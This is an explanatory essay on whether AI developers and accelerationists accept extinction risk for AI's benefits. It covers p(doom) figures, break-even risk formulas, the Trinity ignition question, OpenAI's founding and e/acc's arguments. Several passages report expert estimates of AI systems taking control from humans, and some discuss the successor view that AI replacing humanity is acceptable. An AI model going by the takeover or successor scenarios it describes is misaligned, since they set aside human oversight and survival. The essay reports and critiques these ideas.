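# Public willingness of AI developers and accelerationists to accept extinction risk for AI's benefits

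## What it means to accept a risk of extinction

Several people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that it could end in catastrophe for humanity, and some have estimated the odds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, has given odds as high as 20%. Both have continued to build AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the situation to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still doesn't know how to make it safe. Another Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, asks whether you would board such a plane, and then whether you would build it and let others board. An AI developer is in the position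 of the builder, who risks other people's lives, whereas a passenger who boards risks only their own.

A few AI developers say they have weighed the benefits of AI against the chance of extinction and judged the gamble worthwhile. Others who sound much the same deny that they accept the risk at all. To tell the two groups apart, one has to know what they mean by their risk estimates and what they think would happen if they stopped developing AI.

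### What a p(doom) figure measures

People usually call these odds p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. The expression began as shorthand on internet forums and spread to newspapers in 2023. Two people who both say "20%" often mean different things, because "doom" covers several outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that people who study such risks worry at least as much about "similarly bad" outcomes that leave survivors as they do about extinction. A skeptical blogger, Sebastian Benthall (2026), asks in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* which outcomes those could be.

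A person's estimate of AI risk can more than double depending on whether it covers only mass death or also other permanent harms. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, a 22% chance that AI systems take over, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some way. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) list his estimate as about 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)*. A reader who takes that as his chance of extinction would overstate it by a factor of more than two.

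Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has given similar probabilities for different events. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems take control away from humans. Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*, which reports a BBC radio interview, gives the same range for the chance that they wipe humanity out, with extinction possible within 30 years. Digital Watch's conference report, *Are we creating alien beings?*, gives his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Hinton has also said that his own estimate is above 50%, and that he lowers it to 10% to 20% to account for the opinions of people who disagree with him.

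People also mean different time limits when they give a chance of extinction, and those limits can be misreported. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people mean by the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or soon after the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task). King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time ever. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, shortening ten years to about four.

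A person's p(doom) also depends on what they assume. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of killing everyone. They can honestly give p(doom) as 50% if they assume it arrives, or as 20% if they don't. A reader who commented on King's essay pointed out that the figure also depends on what people do about the danger, so quoting it as if it were fixed encourages fatalism. In 2023, for example, Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, but said it would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

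Growiec and Prettner take the number apart more formally. They consider "transformative" AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, and assign four probabilities: that it arrives in a given period (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions if it arrives (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at the start later goes wrong and cannot correct itself (p₄). Doom can then come about in two ways, through bad goals at the outset or through good goals that go bad:

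p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Very different beliefs lead to similar totals. The rows below use three of the paper's illustrative sets of values. The last column gives the chance of a takeover by an AI that stays on humanity's side, calculated from the same four numbers.

| Belief | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Benign takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
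| AI certain, takeover unlikely | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10.5% |
| AI certain, takeover likely, good goals likely | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

In Growiec and Prettner's account, only a benign takeover brings explosive growth. Someone with the beliefs in the bottom row therefore expects far more from AI than someone in the top row and has much more reason to go ahead, even though their p(doom) is only slightly lower.

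Few speakers do this arithmetic. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four components, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds no standard method for calculating the total. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Hinton has also said that pretty much all the experts can agree the chance of a takeover lies between 1% and 99%, but even this overstates their agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) starts from the gap between Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who estimates 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the probability is effectively zero.

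Surveys narrow the range of estimates only a little. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, and a minority who gave very large numbers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% for an adapted version of the question, answered by the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, so the difference in medians is weak evidence about which group is right.

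Shendruk objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. The objection is correct about how little anyone knows about the danger, but it matters less for judging the person giving the estimate. A developer who sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% has to justify continuing in light of that belief, even if the estimate is wrong.

### Five positions that sound alike

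Some people accept a risk of extinction in the full sense, meaning that they think the risk is real and worth taking. A modest example appears in an exchange on an effective altruism forum, *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?* One participant would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new model in OpenAI's GPT series, given the benefits of AI.

Anthropic defends its work differently. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of how its AI model Claude should behave, the company says it believes in the danger and describes its own development of the technology as "a calculated bet". The bet assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless. This counterfactual argument holds that the risk exists with or without a careful developer, because others will build the technology anyway, and that a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking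 part. Christiano reasoned similarly when he warned in September 2026 that most people could die and, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported, joined OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risks.

LeCun and others who think the extinction risk is negligible do not count as accepting it. He calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", so any disagreement with him is about how large the risk is.

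The successor view is further from common opinion. Its holders think that AI replacing humans could be acceptable or good, because the AIs would carry value forward. Someone with this view might think human extinction is likely and still not count it as doom.

A person can also work on AI while believing that nobody should run a catastrophic risk of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes close to this position in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic in late 2025, puts a double-digit probability on AI destroying the entire future of the human species and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He allows that a prudent civilization would accept some level of risk, but objects that no developer has a plan that comes anywhere near that level. He also thinks Anthropic probably does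 more good than harm, so he accepts the counterfactual argument as well. His prediction about what happens if a careful company stays out is compatible with his judgment about what a well-run world would allow.

### Expected value and the break-even risk

Judging how much risk the benefits could justify requires a way to weigh uncertain outcomes. The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. In the forum exchange about GPT models, somebody replied to the 1 in 10,000 figure with the same calculation and got 800,000 expected deaths, before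 counting future generations. Both figures are averages over a very likely world where everybody survives and an unlikely one where nobody does, not predictions of how many people will live or die.

A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone. If only the lives of people now alive count, and all count equally, a risk-neutral person is indifferent between a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone dying and the certain death of 800,000 people. A risk-averse person prefers a safer option to a gamble of equal expected value, and so would need a larger expected benefit than a risk-neutral person to accept a risk of extinction.

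The simplest model of the decision to build has three outcomes. Give extinction the value 0 and ordinary life without advanced AI the value 1. Let success, meaning advanced AI that goes well, be worth k, and let p be the probability of extinction if somebody builds it. Refusing to build yields 1 for certain. Building yields 0 with probability p and k with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is (1 − p)k. A risk-neutral person builds if

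(1 − p)k > 1, that is, if p < 1 − 1/k.

The threshold p* = 1 − 1/k is the extinction probability above which building AI is no longer worth the risk. If success would make the world a quarter better, k is 1.25 and p* is 20%. If success would be five times as good as ordinary life, p* is 80%, so by this reasoning a person who believes that should build AI even if the chance that it kills everyone is as high as 80%.

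The acceptable risk equals the fraction of the best future's value that people would miss by staying as they are. Someone who thinks ordinary life is already 95% as good as the best future has a k of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and should accept a risk of at most 5%. Accepting a 20% risk implies that life without advanced AI is only 80% as good as the best future.

The letter k stands for value, not money. An economy a hundred times richer may not make life a hundred times better, because each extra dollar usually adds less to well-being than the one before. Economists account for this in their models of acceptable risk, and Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer to do without transformative AI if its extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero.

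A person can also be wary of gambling with value itself. Replacing k with its square root is one way to represent this. It lowers the acceptable risk from 80% to about 55% at k = 5, and from 20% to about 11% at k = 1.25.

### What the formula leaves out

The model treats catastrophe as a single outcome worth nothing. If catastrophe is worth s, because people survive under AI rule or because the AIs that replace them have valuable lives, the threshold becomes (k − 1)/(k − s). With k at 1.25 and s at 0.5, the acceptable risk rises from 20% to 33%. It approaches 100% as s approaches 1, which is why someone with the successor view can accept a large chance of human extinction.

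It also treats the choice as one that comes up once. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post on a model by the economist Charles Jones, warns that a rule which tolerates very high risks when the benefits are large enough leads to ruin if society has to apply it repeatedly. Much smaller risks also accumulate. A civilization that takes a 20% risk of extinction ten times has about an 11% chance of surviving, even if each gamble looked fair at the time. The forum participant's 1 in 10,000 risk per model adds up to about 1% after a hundred models.

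The model adds all gains and losses into one sum, so it makes no difference who bears the risk. A founder with a fortune at stake counts the same as a farmer who has never used a chatbot. The model also has no term for whether either of them agreed to the risk, and critics have objected to this omission since 2023.

Comparing building now only with never building also sets too low a bar, because a developer could wait. If k = 5 and the risk is 20%, building now has an expected value of 4, compared with 1 for never building. If some years of research would cut the risk to 5%, building later is worth 4.75, minus the value lost to the delay. Building now is then better only if the delay loses more than 0.75, which is three quarters of the value of ordinary life. Carlsmith thinks that even a selfish person who cared only about the near term would probably do better to wait at least a few years.

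Waiting or refusing helps only if others do not build AI in the meantime. In the counterfactual argument, AI is coming whatever a company does, with an extinction risk of q if the company stays out and p if it takes part. The company then compares (1 − p)k with (1 − q)k, where k is the value of success. The k cancels, so the company should take part whenever p is lower than q, whether success would be wonderful or barely an improvement. A developer who thinks a 25% risk is terrible, and would never choose it over leaving the world as it is, can still conclude that 25% is better than 30%.

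The argument depends on the premise that refusal would stop nobody. With k = 1.05, taking part at a 25% risk has an expected value of about 0.79, against 0.735 if the company stays out and others go ahead at a 30% risk. Staying out has the higher expected value if there is more than about a one-in-five chance that it would halt the whole enterprise and so keep the world's value at 1. Carlsmith doubts that one company could have that effect. Some competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead regardless. He still thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

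### Why a quotation does not settle a speaker's attitude

A developer who says the risk of extinction is 20% and keeps working could have any of several reasons. A risk-neutral person would continue if they thought success would make the world more than 25% better. A risk-averse person using the square-root rule would need to expect an improvement of more than about 56%. Someone else might care little for the benefits but think rivals would run a 30% risk. Another person might like the work and the money and not have thought hard about any of this.

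Critics often treat a person's work in AI as evidence that he doesn't believe his own warnings about it. In November 2026 Christiano, by then a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said that building AI as fast as possible would bring roughly an even chance of a takeover. The reporter Joe Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, answered that Christiano's conduct undermines his theory, and asked why people who believed such things would not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. This objection holds only if ripping out the wires, or resigning, would lower the risk more than serving on the board does, and Christiano evidently thinks it would not. He may be wrong about how much one board member can achieve, but that would not make him insincere.

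The counterfactual argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AI anyway. Carlsmith admits this, and gives an example of a bad version: others will build it, and "I want to be part of the action".

A better test is whether speakers would continue if every rival could be trusted to stop. Those who would continue want the benefits enough to run the risk for them. Carlsmith's own answer is that medical and economic gains do not currently justify the danger, and he supports enforced limits to ensure that no one builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He writes that he wishes he were more confident that his employer, Anthropic, would drop out if that became the right choice.

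## 1942 to 2022: Earlier decisions and arguments about risking everyone

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, had to consider whether their work might end all life on Earth. They also feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. They calculated the risk and went ahead because they came to believe it was zero or very close to zero.

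### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility to perhaps eight physicists at Berkeley that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If an explosion started that reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton.

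Most of this story comes from Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science journalist John Horgan, includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled working out how easily nitrogen nuclei could fuse and finding that fusion was "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, but Teller still gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos to study more fully.

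Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. The report shows how the physicists reasoned, but not exactly what they had written down when the bomb was set off. They reasoned that a fire would spread only if each newly heated region of air produced energy faster than it lost it. Nitrogen fusion would produce the energy, and most of the loss would come from hot electrons radiating light, which escapes because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

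The margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter, and it became thin at around 100 billion degrees. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have heated the air that much, and even then the physicists expected the reaction to die out, because light would gain energy by colliding with the hot electrons and carry it away. But they had analyzed only a simple advancing front of fire, and they allowed a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work highly desirable.

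The project's first bomb test, Trinity, took place on July 16, 1945. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. When Horgan asked whether the danger had crossed his mind as he watched the test, Bethe said no. He had been worrying that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

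Bethe sounded less certain nearer the time. Time reported him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition of the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely". In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken", but by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". He may have been mild at first partly out of courtesy to a nervous public. But his early tone matches that of the technical report, and the physicists of 1945 probably had a very strong argument but not a proof. The laws of physics either allowed the atmosphere to burn or they didn't, so any probability the physicists could have given would have measured the chance that they had made a mistake.

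### Compton's three in a million

One famous probability comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton had decided the project should proceed only if the chance of a bomb vaporizing the world was below three in a million. In Horgan's account of the interview, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were slightly below one in three million. The first figure is nine times the second, and is a limit Compton set in advance rather than the result of a calculation.

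There is some reason to believe the story. Compton was the official Oppenheimer went to in 1942, and Bethe confirmed that Compton kept worrying about the danger long after the theorists had dismissed it.

The case against it is stronger. Buck's article appeared fourteen years after the test, and her account is the only source for the number. When a 1975 article revived the story, Bethe replied that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. He also said that Compton never saw his calculations. The 1946 report compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no odds, so it is hard to see where a figure like three in a million came from. Compton probably did think that some risk of ending the world would have been too high, but it is doubtful that anyone at Los Alamos or Chicago applied a numerical rule.

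People repeat the number anyway, and it is useful for comparison. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. Several AI developers and researchers now give estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, and 10% is at the low end of them. A 10% chance of extinction is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

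Buck also quoted Compton as saying that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind". If Compton meant it, he would have stopped even though a rival might not, which is what Carlsmith hopes Anthropic would do if necessary. But a German bomb would have heated the same air, so an American refusal would have protected the world only if the Germans had noticed the danger too. The choice Compton described no longer existed by the time of the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

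### Delay against extinction

Compton reportedly weighed the risk of extinction against losing a war. For most advocates of AI, the alternative to taking the risk is going without the technology's benefits or getting them later. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked how much value is lost when technological progress is delayed, and how that loss compares with a change in the risk of extinction.

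Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, forfeits about 10³⁸ potential lives, or some 10²⁹ every second. His estimate assumes that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and that an advanced civilization might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the stars together could run 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If simulated people are not possible and each star instead supports ten billion biological humans, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

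Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although this appears to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses a hundredth of the total value, which is about what cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains. Bostrom accordingly wrote that a one-point reduction is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

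Writers who cite the paper have mostly taken up this second half of the argument. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they now typically use the phrase for what humanity would lose by failing to expand into space, though Bostrom coined it for what is lost by expanding late.

His conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist, on giving later lives the same weight as earlier ones when adding them up, and on assuming that those lives would be worth living. He thought the first two assumptions could be relaxed a good deal. His numbers have a more awkward implication when put into the break-even formula from the previous section. If success is worth trillions of times as much as ordinary life, k is in the trillions and the acceptable risk, 1 − 1/k, is almost 100%. So a person with these values should accept almost any risk if the choice is between building AI now and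 never building it, but almost no avoidable risk if waiting would make it safer. The same values can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on whether waiting is possible and whether it would help.

Bostrom's paper defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. AIs built by humans might well count as such life. Under this definition, the end of the human species would not necessarily be a loss, which is compatible with the successor view.

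The paper's last section discusses people who count only those now alive. This is roughly the person-affecting view, which holds that outcomes matter for particular people, and not for people who might never exist. For those who hold it, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short. Bostrom put the average loss at 40 years for each of the six billion people then living, or 240 billion years of life. He thought this terrible toll was in the same range as those of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be one very important cause among others.

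Speed matters much more on this view if some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the technology. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of that below about 1%, because people forecast technology so badly. If advanced medicine could stop aging, everyone who dies before it arrives loses a potentially very long life. Someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety over speed, but someone who counts only present people has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the near-certainty of dying of old age. Bostrom did not settle how to weigh them in 2003 and returned to the question in a 2026 paper.

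### Altman's joke and the founding of OpenAI

In early June 2015, Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, interviewed Sam Altman on stage at the company's Open Air conference. Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI "will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" and that "in the meantime, there will be great companies created with serious machine learning".

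TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives this longer wording. Most people quote a version that comes from Weinberger's (2015) same-day report, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, which left out "sort of" and ended the sentence at "great companies". Omitting the hedge makes Altman sound surer than he was. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* describes people sharing the remark years later without its date or second half, as if he had made it as head of OpenAI about its current products.

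Writers have disagreed about how serious Altman was. TechRadar described the line as a joke, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, calls it "at least partially in jest". Galef (2015) took it as real concern in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, written within days for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The rest of the interview supports Galef. Altman said that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef calculated that $100 billion was about 10,000 times the size of the institute's own grant program.

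Altman wrote seriously about the danger in two blog posts the same year, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He also thought AI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but said this was not the default outcome. He asked governments to regulate its development, hoping this would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

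So Altman's joke reflected a sincere belief, but it is much weaker evidence that he thought the trade was a good one. Read literally, the sentence describes some profitable years followed by the end of the world, a bargain hardly anyone would defend. It also leaves out why someone who believed it would start an AI company, as Altman did six months later.

Altman had given his reason in private about ten days before the conference. On May 25 he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world and startup-like pay for the people who built it. Musk replied two hours later that it was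 "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

This is the counterfactual argument in its simplest form, made seven months before OpenAI existed. Altman gave no evidence in his email for the premise that nobody could stop AI. His call for regulation is compatible with that premise, since he wanted rules that would slow some developers and did not expect them to stop everyone. But he compared only a future in which Google built AI first with one in which his own group did, and did not ask how a new, well-funded competitor would affect the pace of the race.

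Altman and Musk did plan a safeguard. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to an email that OpenAI has since published. The rule covered only release, so it would not have stopped the organization from building something dangerous. It also left the decision to a board that would include Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect.

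OpenAI (2015) publicly announced itself on December 11 as a nonprofit that would try to benefit "humanity as a whole" without needing to make money. Its founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. They thought it would be important, when such AI came within reach, to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Musk has also cited a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page as a reason for starting OpenAI. By Musk's account, Page was untroubled by the idea of AI replacing humans.

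The announcement on OpenAI's website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the phrase originally ended "as is possible safely". Conn (2015) copied the original text in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it appeared, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording.

The missing word matters because an early critic attacked the plan on that point. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) tells a story about a simple nuclear device that blows up half the planet if its builder makes a mistake. The world's elites worry that one country will monopolize it, so they mail instructions to every household, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed. Spreading a technology widely keeps any one group from controlling it but gives more people the chance to cause an accident, and the founders were worried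 about both dangers.

### Double or nothing with the world

Everyone discussed so far had some reason to take part besides wanting to gamble. The Manhattan Project physicists thought the danger was negligible, and Altman thought AI was coming regardless. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried a question in which no such reason applied. Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, then a major cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away most of his fortune. He described himself as a Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce.

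In the 2022 *Conversations with Tyler* episode "Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism," Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

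The expected value of one round is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 Earths. Each round therefore raises the expected value by 2% but cuts the chance that anything survives by almost half.

| Rounds | Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

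After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anyone is still alive is roughly one in 840. A risk-neutral player has no reason to stop, because the eleventh round is as good a bet as the first. Cowen objected to this, asking whether he couldn't "just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin game in which the prize doubles with every successful toss. Its expected prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to enter. In Cowen's version, a player who follows expected value forever is practically certain to destroy the world.

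Bankman-Fried replied that this was not necessarily so: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." That happens in one run in 840, and for a risk-neutral person the prize in that run is large enough to make up for the other 839. He never explicitly said that he would play, but he accepted the hypothetical and defended its consequences when Cowen pressed him on them.

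He did require that the two Earths be in universes that could not affect each other. Otherwise, people from the first might eventually have colonized the second, and the copy would add less than a full Earth's worth of value. This condition mattered more than he made it sound, because Cowen's bet is only just favorable. If the second Earth were worth less than about 96% of the first, a risk-neutral person should refuse the bet. In the terms of the previous section, k is 2 and the break-even risk is 50%, one percentage point above the risk Cowen set.

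People with other attitudes would clearly refuse the game. Someone who follows the square-root rule for risk aversion would accept a risk of at most about 29% for a doubling. Someone with a person-affecting view would refuse at any odds, because a second Earth full of new people does not benefit the people on the first.

Bankman-Fried's answer is the plainest public statement of risk neutrality about civilization. In Cowen's game, the player has no rivals, the odds are exact, and the world is fine if nobody plays, so the choice depends only on the player's attitude to risk. But Bankman-Fried was not an AI developer, and Cowen was testing a moral theory, so the exchange is not evidence of what people at AI companies think.

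Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reposted the passage after Judge Lewis Kaplan, sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm, Alameda, was spending FTX customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and Bahamas real estate. The fraud does not refute risk neutrality as a theory, because a risk-neutral person who gave full weight to the customers' losses might have left their money alone.

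## 2022 to 2025: Accelerationists and supporters of AI successors

When Cowen interviewed him, Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them fear that AI could cause extinction. A few months later, in May 2022, an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a rival movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that mocked effective altruism. Its supporters want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several users responded by asking what e/acc was.

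Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company and left to found Extropic, which designs AI hardware. Forbes identified him in December 2023, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. He then told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, that he had wanted to counter a spreading pessimism about technology. He considers such pessimism dangerous because he thinks people who expect a bad future help bring it about.

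### The argument from physics

Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes an early e/acc manifesto, according to which the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped" and the universe is "an optimization process" that creates ever-expanding life. Verdon and his co-founder, who goes by bayeslord, gave a fuller version of the reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which starts from the way living things use energy. An organism survives by taking in free energy (energy that can do work) and giving off waste heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that life began because matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb more of it and turn more of it into heat.

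Verdon and bayeslord extend this to everything that came later. In their account, organisms that copy themselves burn more energy, which gives rise to evolution. Intelligent animals find resources faster because they spot patterns, and consciousness appears once intelligence grows complex enough. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources to the ones that use them best. Verdon and bayeslord credit this view of capitalism to Nick Land, the English philosopher who wrote accelerationism's founding text. Land was blunter about where it led, and wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

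Their claim that the universe "exponentially favors" energy-hungry futures draws on a theorem about small, noisy systems. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, in suitable units, then

P(process) / P(same process in reverse) = e^σ.

A process with σ = 10 is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. But this compares a process only with itself running backwards. Comparing two different futures also requires knowing how easily matter can get from its present state to each of them. A dry log would produce a lot of entropy by burning, yet it can lie in a forest for decades if nothing lights it. So the theorem does not show that the civilization that uses the most energy is the most likely one.

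Verdon and bayeslord also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. They infer that society should let many people try many things, and that regulators who suppress variety slow everyone down. This reasoning applies less well to a whole civilization than to startups. Most startups fail while others carry on, but humanity has only one civilization, so no other would take over after a fatal mistake.

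In 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu put a similar objection to Verdon in an interview. Hsu suggested that people who fear AI would take all the variety they could get, provided the chance of a disaster for humans was as low as possible. Verdon said that they "can't make that trade", because anyone who suppresses extreme outcomes also loses the breakthroughs, and a society that is too rigid eventually cracks. He may be right about many regulations, but he gave no reason to think that every rule against the worst outcomes also prevents the best ones.

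Verdon measures progress by how much free energy a civilization captures and uses to maintain itself and grow. The usual yardstick is the Kardashev scale, named after a Soviet astronomer. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilization that uses P watts scores

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which scores 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. Hsu's example of success by e/acc standards was a civilization that captures half the Sun's energy, which would score about 2.03. The score depends only on power, so it would be the same whether people ran that civilization or machines ran it after humans went extinct.

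### From what the universe favors to what people should want

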